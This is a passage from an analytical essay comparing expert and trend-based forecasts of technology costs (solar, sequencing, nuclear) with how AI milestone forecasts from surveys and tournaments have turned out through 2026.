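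Experts underestimated how quickly solar power would get cheaper. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams had made them using the large models of energy and the economy that inform international climate policy. The average projection was a fall of 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. If the 2010 cost was 100, the average projection for 2020 was 77, the lowest was above 54, and the actual cost was about 20. Extending the long-run decline of about 10% a year would have given 35.

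Way and colleagues put much of the blame on limits that the modellers set by hand. Many models had a "floor cost" below which solar power could never fall, and real prices repeatedly went through the floor. The modellers had a practical reason for the limits, because without them the models would switch the whole world to solar at an implausible speed. But they had no evidence for the particular values, and every limit pushed the results towards dearer and scarcer renewables. (The teams called their results projections, not forecasts, though governments used them for planning all the same.)

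A direct comparison of expert forecasts with trend lines gave a similar result. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared past expert elicitations with simple models for six energy technologies. Expert elicitations are structured interviews or surveys that ask specialists for a range of future costs with probabilities attached. Some of the models assumed that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, a generalised form of Moore's law. Others used Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

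Actual 2019 costs fell within the models' ranges much more often than within the experts'. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a research centre that took part, adds that the models' central estimates were closer for five of the six technologies. The experts were also more confident than the models, tending to give narrower ranges.

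The models were too pessimistic as well. For five of the six technologies, both methods gave central estimates above the true cost. Even if the six were independent and errors in either direction were equally likely, at least five estimates would be too high about 11% of the time (7 chances in 64). They weren't independent, since the same subsidies and the same Chinese factories affected several of them. Meng and colleagues suspect that changes across the whole energy sector made costs fall faster than before. If so, the faster decline surprised everyone who relied on past data, not just the experts. Only the experts' additional error, beyond that of the models, counts as underreaction.

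Wind specialists also lowered their cost forecasts sharply. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that the costs experts expected in 2020 were half those predicted in a 2015 survey.

### A hundred times cheaper than the trend

DNA sequencing improved faster than any energy technology. In the data Farmer and Lafond used, the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome fell by an average of 57% a year over twelve years, or more than twenty-thousandfold. But the fall was very uneven. The American genome institute that collected the figures put the cost at about $95 million in 2001, $7 million in 2007 and $5,000 in 2013.

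A forecaster in 2007 who extended the trend of the previous six years would have predicted that sequencing a human genome would cost roughly $500,000 in 2013. The actual cost was a hundred times lower, because new machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once replaced the older method soon after 2007. Like Shannon's aeroplane, this was a change that even careful extrapolation of the exponential trend would have missed.

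*The real cost of sequencing* explains how such jumps can still add up to something like an exponential over decades. Each method follows an S-curve, with slow early progress, a rapid middle stretch and then a plateau, and the long trend is several of these curves stacked together. So a forecaster may correctly see that the current method is nearing its limits but wrongly expect the trend to stall. Chollet's puzzles were an example of this in AI. But the trend continues only if somebody finds the next method, which isn't guaranteed.

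### Reactors, carbon capture and hydrogen

Experts were repeatedly too optimistic about nuclear power, which was also once seen as the technology of the future. Farmer and Lafond cite a study which found that forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. The cost of nuclear electricity there rose by a factor of two or three instead of falling. The experts kept making the same error even though they had decades of experience building reactors.

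The IEA was slow to expect growth in solar but quick to expect it in nuclear power. AEI's *Hits and misses* finds that nuclear generation has trailed every one of the agency's "normative" scenarios since 2010. Those scenarios set out what it would take to reach a climate target, so the misses are weaker evidence of bad forecasting, as with the flat solar projections. The University of Technology Sydney's *IEA World Energy Outlook critical review 2000 2020* finds that over two decades the agency overestimated fossil fuels, nuclear power and carbon capture and underestimated renewables. A preference for the kind of energy system the agency already knew would produce that pattern, but a general blindness to exponential growth would not.

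Carbon capture traps carbon dioxide from power stations and factories and buries it. It has been in commercial use for fifty years, mostly to push more oil out of the ground. Way and colleagues report that its costs haven't declined. Gaurav Gharde of the Tyndall Centre, who reviewed twenty years of British energy scenarios, calls their reliance on technologies like this a "persistent blind spot".

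Gharde puts green hydrogen, which producers make by splitting water with renewable electricity, on the same list. Way and colleagues include electrolysers, the machines that split the water, among the technologies whose costs fall exponentially. It may be years before anyone knows who is right. *The structure of technological learning* shows that several defensible models of how electrolysers get cheaper give materially different forecasts, even when they all assume the same learning rate. Forecasters can therefore extrapolate a young technology's cost trend in more than one reasonable way.

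Fusion is a well-known example of a technology that has taken longer than experts predicted. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who chaired a 1955 United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted there that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. More than seventy years later, nobody sells electricity from it.

Older forecasts for energy as a whole were also too high. In *The IIASA scenarios of 1981 compared with the IEW results of 1992*, Schrattenholzer (1992) checked two world energy scenarios from an international institute in Austria and found that the lower one was closer to what had actually happened by 1990.

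### Only the winners get called exponential

People who say that experts underpredict exponential technologies have usually chosen the technologies after seeing them grow, as Yudkowsky did with flight and nuclear energy. If experts predicted moderate progress for everything, they would be too pessimistic about technologies that took off and too optimistic about those that stalled. Anyone who looked only at the first group would find a bias towards pessimism, even if the errors balanced overall.

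Way and colleagues write that for the vast majority of technologies, costs after inflation have stayed roughly constant. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that hadn't clearly improved, among them nuclear electricity, crude oil and Brazilian ethanol. They disclosed this, and it made sense for their purpose, but they could identify those 13 only because they had the full record. A forecaster in 1970 wouldn't have known that nuclear power would be among them.

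A fair test would score every long-range forecast that experts made, whether or not the technology succeeded. Open Philanthropy looked for such a test but found little it could learn from, as *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes. Many forecasts were too vague to score, such as one from 1964 that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and there was usually no simple trend line to compare their forecasts with.

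Two of the precise forecasts it lists were for quantities that had been growing fast, and both were good but slightly too high. A 1980 forecast put world population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, when the true figure was about 6.1 billion. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by the same year, and it reached about 370. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters underestimated the pace of progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology, which is also hard to explain by a single bias.

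### How far to trust a trend

If experts are unreliable, the obvious alternative is to extrapolate past trends. Farmer and Lafond tested how well that works on the 53 technologies they kept, which ranged from transistors to beer. For each projection, they chose a past date, took the average yearly change in cost over the previous five years, and extended it up to twenty years ahead. They made more than 6,000 projections and compared each with what happened.

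The errors grew with distance in a regular way. In the simplest version of their model, the variance of the error is proportional to:

τ + τ²/m

Here τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used in the estimate. The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate because costs don't return to their old path after a shock. The second comes from not knowing the true trend, and it is the larger term at long range. Twenty years ahead, the sum is 100 for a forecaster with five past changes and about 32 for one with 33. The second forecaster's typical error is still more than half as large as the first's.

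Solar panel prices followed one of the steadiest trends in technology, falling by an average of about 10% a year over the 33 yearly changes in Farmer and Lafond's data. Panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Using a fuller model, in which one year's shock carries over into the next, Farmer and Lafond made a central forecast for 2030 that works out at about 15 cents. But their 95% range runs from about 2 cents to $1.13, and they gave a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

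They found no significant bias in either direction for forecasts up to eleven years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than the trend, so extending the trend was if anything a little optimistic across many technologies, whereas it was too pessimistic for six energy technologies in the 2010s. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six rules on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law did best. But the choice of rule matters less than that result suggests. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that when Moore's law gives a large error, Wright's law usually gives a similar one in the same direction.

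### How far away is AGI, and in what units?

The date of a milestone depends on how far away it is and how quickly the technology is approaching it. Farmer and Lafond give an example in which a rival source of electricity costs a third as much as solar and never gets cheaper. With solar costs falling by about 10% a year, the number of years until the two are equal is the logarithm of the gap divided by the rate of progress:

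ln(3) / 0.10 ≈ 11 years

An expert who thinks the cost of solar power falls by only 5% a year will predict that it takes 22 years to reach the price it has to beat. Somebody can then look up the actual rate and halve the forecast. This is the sense in which experts underpredicted solar power. The forecast can be corrected because dollars per watt measure the same thing in 1980 and 2013, and because everyone knows the price to beat.

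Before 2020, researchers could measure compute, but nobody knew how much more of it AGI would take. If the gap in the solar example had been 300 instead of 3, the answer would have been 57 years at the same rate of progress. A respondent who gave a long date in 2016 may have underestimated the growth of compute, or may have extrapolated it perfectly and thought the gap was large. The solar record is a reason to suspect that respondents underestimated growth, but it has no bearing on whether they misjudged the gap.

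A measured input such as computing speed can be misleading on its own. In a 1961 discussion reported by Muehlhauser, Marvin Minsky said that an IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, might conceivably be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory, though he doubted it. By 2015, a Samsung phone was 2.9 million times faster than an IBM 704. Someone who predicted that increase exactly in 1961 would have made a remarkable forecast but would still have known very little about when AGI would arrive.

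Even the compute used to train AI was hard to forecast. OpenAI's estimate that compute for the largest training runs was growing tenfold a year rested on only about five yearly changes. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also fluctuate more, and their fitted line implies very large fluctuations for something that grows tenfold a year. With those numbers, the simple formula would forecast growth of eight orders of magnitude from 2017 to 2025, with a standard error of about three and a half orders of magnitude. The 95% range would run from roughly tenfold growth to a million-billionfold.

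Actual growth from AlphaGo Zero in 2017 to Grok 4 in 2025 was about three and a half orders of magnitude. That is far below the trend but only 1.3 standard errors from it, so an error of this size is not unusual. None of the 53 technologies improved nearly this fast, however, so the calculation extrapolates Farmer and Lafond's results well beyond their data. A researcher who didn't base an AGI forecast on that trend was not making the same mistake as a modeller who ignored thirty years of solar prices.

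Measures of what AI could do had a different problem, the lack of a stable unit. Farmer and Lafond complain that few technologies have one. A television from 1990 and one from 2010 are different products, so a series of television prices hides most of the progress. AI benchmarks are worse, because researchers replace a test once models do well on it. The error rate on ImageNet was a good series from 2010 to 2015, but it could not fall below zero, and there was no rule for converting it into the share of human jobs AI could do.

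The reasons experts gave for expecting a trend to stop are the part of the energy record that applies best to AI. The IEA assumed that solar growth would end when governments stopped increasing their support, and many AI researchers assumed that compute growth would end when companies stopped increasing their budgets. The minimum costs that solar modellers assumed resemble the belief that deep learning would soon stop improving. In each case, experts noticed a real limit but thought it was closer than it was, with little evidence about where it lay. Solar modellers made this error without any equivalent of an AI winter to remember, so AI researchers could have made it without being influenced by memories of one.

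It may also be better to ask experts to describe a young technology than to predict its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reviews evidence that specialists are poor at predicting such costs but good at describing features such as how complex the parts are and how much each installation needs customising. Researchers can then look up how quickly costs fell for other technologies with similar features. When one team tried this on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, its ranges overlapped with 83 to 100% of the actual costs. The method requires similar technologies with known histories. Solar panels could be compared with other small, mass-produced devices, but there is no completed case of AGI to use for comparison.

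## How the forecasts with dates turned out

It is too early to say whether the 2016 respondents were wrong about HLMI, but they also forecast 32 smaller milestones, and many of those dates have now passed. Grace and colleagues asked a random subset of at least 24 people about each milestone. They defined a milestone as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it in less than a year if it chose to. The answers are the best direct test of forecasting before 2020 because the survey fixed the list of tasks in advance, so nobody could pick out the ones that AI later did quickly.

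### The verdicts of 2023

Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones. He estimated from the respondents' probabilities that they had expected about nine. To allow for the "less than a year" in the question, he compared what AI could do in February 2023 with the forecasts for February 2022, about 5.5 years after the survey.

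He also gave the respondents a Brier score, a standard measure of how good a set of probabilities was:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave a 90% chance to an event that happened gets (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, while someone who gave it 10% gets 0.81. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The respondents scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if every date had been 1.5 times further off, and 0.29 if every date had been 1.5 times closer.

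Alexander counted six milestones that came sooner than the median forecast and six that came later. Only Angry Birds fell outside the respondents' 90% confidence range. On the evidence available in early 2023, AI researchers did not generally forecast dates that were too late.

The score shows less skill than it seems to. Ten milestones out of 32 is 31%, and giving every milestone a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. So the respondents were right about how much AI would do, but the score alone doesn't show that they knew which tasks would come first. Levermore found some evidence that they did, because the score worsened to 0.31 when he randomly shuffled the dates among the milestones, though he reports only one shuffle.

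The verdicts were also partly a matter of opinion. Levermore's 90% range for the number of milestones reached was 7 to 15. According to a note on Rethink Priorities' cross-post, he changed his mind about two milestones, and that alone moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

### Near dates and distant dates

The respondents' total was about right partly because two errors cancelled out. They had given eight milestones at least an even chance of happening by Levermore's cut-off. On his estimates, about five of those should have happened, and four did. The four that didn't were laundry and three video-game tasks. Of the other 24 milestones, about four should have happened, and six did. AI was slightly slower than expected on the tasks respondents thought were close and slightly faster on the ones they thought were further away, though these differences are small enough to be chance.

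Scoring the forecasts so early could show almost nothing about the most distant dates. Levermore rounded each forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, so a milestone with a median date of 2023 got the same 10% as one with a median of 2066. Four milestones had medians at least twenty years away: winning the Putnam mathematics competition, proving publishable theorems, writing a bestseller, and deciphering an unknown language from a single parallel text. None had happened by 2023, so each added a penalty of only 0.01, which is nearly perfect. The penalty would have been the same if their medians had been 2030 or 2100.

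The comparison with later and earlier dates has the same weakness. Dividing the time to each date by 1.5 moves the forecast for the theorems from 2066 to about 2049, which doesn't change a score taken in 2023. Levermore's test therefore covered dates up to about ten years away, while the dispute over the long AGI forecasts is about dates forty years away.

### Mathematics

The distant dates forecast for mathematics were much too late. Respondents gave AI a 10% chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2051. AI had reached that level by 2026.

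The evidence comes from problems easier and harder than those on the Putnam. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) reports that DeepMind's systems came within a point of a gold medal at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and that several systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025. *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard problems with checkable answers, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. A system that can do this seems very unlikely to lose to undergraduates on questions with known solutions.

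The date for theorems was 2066, but the wording matters more here because it requires AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems publishable in top journals, "including generating the theorems to prove". In May 2026, AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a mathematician writes that they would have recommended accepting the paper "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted it to the Annals of Mathematics, a leading journal. No earlier AI-generated proof had come close to that standard.

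More results followed within months. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) reports a trial in which AI systems earned at least one passing grade on seven of ten problems, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs came later that year.

"Routinely" is more doubtful. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) concludes that AI can solve a well-defined research problem 90% of the time without help. But it also reports that of 49 open problems collected by the makers of FrontierMath, AI had solved five alone and five with people, or about 20% in all. The one "major advance" and the one "breakthrough" among these ten both came from AI working with people. The 90% figure is therefore a better guide to problems whose answers somebody already knows than to open ones.

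People had also posed all these problems, so a strict judge could say that AI has met the part of the milestone about proving theorems but not the part about choosing them. Even if AI needed another ten years to learn to choose theorems worth proving, the forecast of 2066 would still have been thirty years too late.

The size of these errors depends only slightly on which median one uses. Alexander's dates are plain medians, while the curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to the answers give 2059 for theorems, 2050 for the Putnam and 2049 for a bestseller.

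### Running, folding and building

The forecast for running was almost exactly right. Respondents expected a two-legged robot to beat the fastest people over five kilometres of city streets by 2026. In April 2026, a robot built by the Chinese phone maker Honor steered itself through a half-marathon on the outskirts of Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to the Associated Press's *Humanoid robot runs faster than any person ever has* (2026). It averaged 11 minutes and 57 seconds per five kilometres. Joshua Cheptegei took 12 minutes and 35 seconds when he set the world record for 5,000 metres in 2020.

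The event was not a strict test of the forecast, because no robot had to beat human champions in a five-kilometre race. One robot fell at the start and another hit a barrier, but the winner's pace leaves little doubt that a robot could have won such a race. The 2025 winner had taken 2 hours and 40 minutes to cover the same distance as this event, so the forecast looked far too optimistic a year before it came true. The researchers surveyed in 2022 had given a later date, 2032.

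Running fast is a poor guide to what else robots can do. At a competition in Beijing in August 2026, robots beat the human records for 100, 400 and 1,500 metres and the high jump, though under their own rules. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* notes that the event also showed how much work remains before such machines are reliable in the real world. In *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (Popa, 2026), roboticists say that sprinting is the easy part.

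Robots have found it harder to use hands than legs. Respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee by about the end of 2021, and to assemble any Lego set with general-purpose hardware by 2026. Levermore judged in February 2023 that neither milestone had been met. A contest in May 2026 suggests that speed was still a problem for robots doing a similar job. Robots from Figure AI, working in shifts, sorted parcels for ten hours against one person, who took the breaks the law required. ForkLog's *Figure AI's Robots Defeated by Human in Parcel Sorting Contest* (2026) reports that the person slowed down but still won, with 12,924 parcels, or one every 2.8 seconds.

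The contest tested parcel sorting, so it doesn't show whether the laundry forecast was right. Respondents had given a 90% chance that a robot would match the shop employee at folding laundry by 2026. If no robot can do so yet, their forecast was much too optimistic.

### Songs, novels and Angry Birds

The survey's creative milestones were a song "good enough" to reach the American Top 40 and a novel or short story good enough for the New York Times bestseller list. Both are difficult to judge, even after hearing the songs and reading the books. Chart success depends on fame and marketing as well as quality, so an AI song could be good enough and never chart, or chart because people were curious about it. Levermore judged both milestones unmet in February 2023.

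The forecasts for the song depended on how the question was asked, so there is no single one to test. People who were asked for a year gave AI an even chance of success by 2026, but people who were asked for a probability put the chance by then at 27.5%.

The respondents' clearest mistake in the other direction was about Angry Birds, a game in which the player uses a catapult to knock down towers of blocks. They gave AI a 50% chance of beating the best human players on new levels by 2020 and a 90% chance by 2022, but it hadn't done so by the time Levermore and Alexander scored the list. Zhang and colleagues suggested that it might already be feasible and that no large company had made the effort. The organisers of the annual Angry Birds contest disagreed, as they suspected that deep learning was badly suited to the game. *DeepPHY* (August 2025) still used 34 Angry Birds levels to test how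 well AI models reason about physics.

Both explanations could be right for different years. The ARC-AGI-3 results showed that the best models of 2026 can work out unfamiliar games from scratch, though outplaying the best human specialists is a higher standard. A task can be "feasible" under the survey's definition even if nobody tries to automate it, so the lack of a winning program is weaker evidence that the task is infeasible than it would be for a task that companies want to automate.

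The table gives Alexander's median dates. The ranges run from the 10% date to the 90% date and are calculated from Levermore's table. Milestones last judged in 2023 may have been reached since.

| Milestone | 50% date | 10% to 90% range | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 2031–2071 | Reached by 2026, judging by results on other problems | *The Shape of Math To Come*; Todd |
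| Prove publishable theorems, including choosing them | 2066 | 2026–2106 | Proofs reached in 2026, on problems that people had posed | *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* |
| Write a bestselling novel or story | 2046 | 2026–2066 | Unmet in February 2023 | Levermore |
| Compose a Top 40 song | 2026 | 2021–2036 | Unmet in February 2023 | Levermore |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2021 | 2018–2026 | Unmet in February 2023 | Levermore |
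| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | 2021–2031 | Unmet in February 2023 | Levermore |
| Beat the fastest people over 5 km | 2026 | 2021–2036 | Faster pace over a half-marathon in April 2026 | Associated Press |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2018–2022 | Unmet in February 2023 | Levermore |

### Where the errors fell

In 2023 Levermore and Planned Obsolescence, a blog where Cotra writes about AI progress, both reported that AI had improved at language and programming faster than the 2016 respondents expected, and at games and robotics more slowly. AI has since improved faster than they expected at mathematics too, and their forecasts there were off by much more.

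The pattern doesn't quite follow the split between intellectual and physical tasks, since Angry Birds is overdue even though it needs no body, and the running robots arrived on time. Effort explains part of it, because companies spent far more on language models than on software that plays Angry Birds. Respondents may also have ranked tasks by how hard people find them, which would explain why they expected machines to fold a shirt before winning the Putnam.

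The errors correlate better with how far off respondents thought a task was. AI was late on several of the tasks they expected in about five years, and decades early on the two mathematics tasks they thought were distant. The ten-year forecasts look good. Fifteen milestones had a median of exactly ten years, so about half of them should have happened by mid-2026. Alexander counted six that had happened by early 2023, and the running robots make seven. Zhang and colleagues thought in 2022 that an eighth, reading aloud like a voice actor, might already be feasible. Some of the rest have probably been reached since, which would make the ten-year forecasts slightly too cautious.

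A pattern like this can appear without any bias. If people judge difficulty with a lot of random error, the tasks they expect to be solved soonest will tend to be harder than they think, and the tasks they expect to be solved last will tend to be easier. Also, by 2026 a forecast of 2066 could have proved too late but not yet too early.

Still, the respondents had given each of the four most distant milestones at most a 10% chance by 2026. If those chances were right and the milestones were independent, two or more would happen about 5% of the time. AI has reached the Putnam milestone and the main part of the one about theorems. The same advances produced both, so the milestones weren't independent and the result is less surprising than a 5% event would be. But it is still decent evidence that researchers were too pessimistic about mathematics in particular.

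These results don't translate easily into a verdict on HLMI. The Putnam milestone took less than a third of the 35 years respondents expected, and shrinking the 45-year HLMI forecast in the same proportion gives about 2030. But laundry had already taken 1.2 times as long as expected when Levermore checked, and stretching the HLMI forecast by that much gives 2071. HLMI requires both abilities, so it can't arrive before the slower one.

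The milestones also fit badly with the idea that memories of the AI winters made researchers cautious about everything. General caution would have pushed the near-term forecasts later too, but those were, if anything, too early. The two mathematics forecasts could reflect caution about distant goals only, or respondents may have overestimated how hard proofs are for machines.

### Forecasts made after 2019

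Later forecasts can show whether underprediction persists, and whether people with no memory of the AI winters also underpredict. Because the later forecasters had different evidence, their results can't establish that the 2016 respondents reasoned badly.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy paid for a tournament on AI progress at Metaculus, with prize money for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked where each true value fell within the forecasters' range. Across all the questions, the forecasts showed no overall tendency to be too high or too low. But forecasters underestimated scores on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. The overestimates may mean little for AI, since one of the computing measures mostly covered supercomputers that run scientific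 simulations. The forecasts were only slightly better than chance and much less accurate than Metaculus's usual ones.

Two years later, professional forecasters were further off. In a 2021 contest described by Planned Obsolescence, they predicted that the best model would score about 13% on MATH, a set of difficult school competition problems, by June 2022. They thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%. Jacob Steinhardt, the machine-learning professor who ran the contest, had expected even slower progress. A year later he made new forecasts for MATH and for a broad test of knowledge, and both results fell near the middle of his ranges. He had apparently corrected his expectations after one clear surprise, at least on those two tests.

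The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 compared 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions settled so far. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across that question and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

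If the field's memories caused the caution, we would expect AI experts to be more cautious than outsiders, and here they were less so. (A tournament about existential risk may have attracted experts who already expected fast progress, which weakens the comparison.)

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture at least 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the total was about 10,000. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. Combining everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but there was no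 evidence that the combined forecasts were more accurate than extending the trend.

By 2025 some people had learned to predict benchmark results. Epoch AI analysed forecasts by 421 people, most fairly new to AI. Their median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2030.

| What they forecast | Level when they forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
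| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

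The benchmark forecasts were good on the whole, though some were too high and others too low. They were too high on software repairs, and so was *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. It predicted a best score of 85% by mid-2025, while AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts the actual figure at 74.5%. The worst error in the survey was on revenue, which grew almost fivefold in a year.

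People with short HLMI timelines did no better on these questions than people with longer ones. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still doubt that higher scores bring HLMI much closer. Accurate one-year forecasts therefore give little reason to trust a person's date for HLMI, whether early or late.

These forecasters had volunteered because they followed AI closely. Researchers in general were still far too cautious about mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, in which the median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054, but it happened in less than two years. Todd was arguing publicly at the time that AGI might arrive by 2030, but had put the chance of a Millennium Prize solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

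Forecasts about software work have become outdated almost as quickly. In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts to predict the longest software task, on METR's measure, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

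Cotra made a similar mistake, although she had placed third among the 421 forecasters of 2025. In January 2026 she predicted how long the software tasks that AI could complete half the time would be by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours in case a recent acceleration was real, and gave only a 20% chance to anything above 40. Within two months a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from five. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative", and that she now expected more than 100 hours by December.

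The new measurement was very imprecise, with a 95% range from 5 to 66 hours, so she may have revised too far. But reluctance to extrapolate can't explain her January forecast, and it didn't explain her 2020 report either. Instead, progress sped up that year, which surprised even some of the most bullish forecasters. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the extent to which AI was by then speeding up its own development was "very unexpected".
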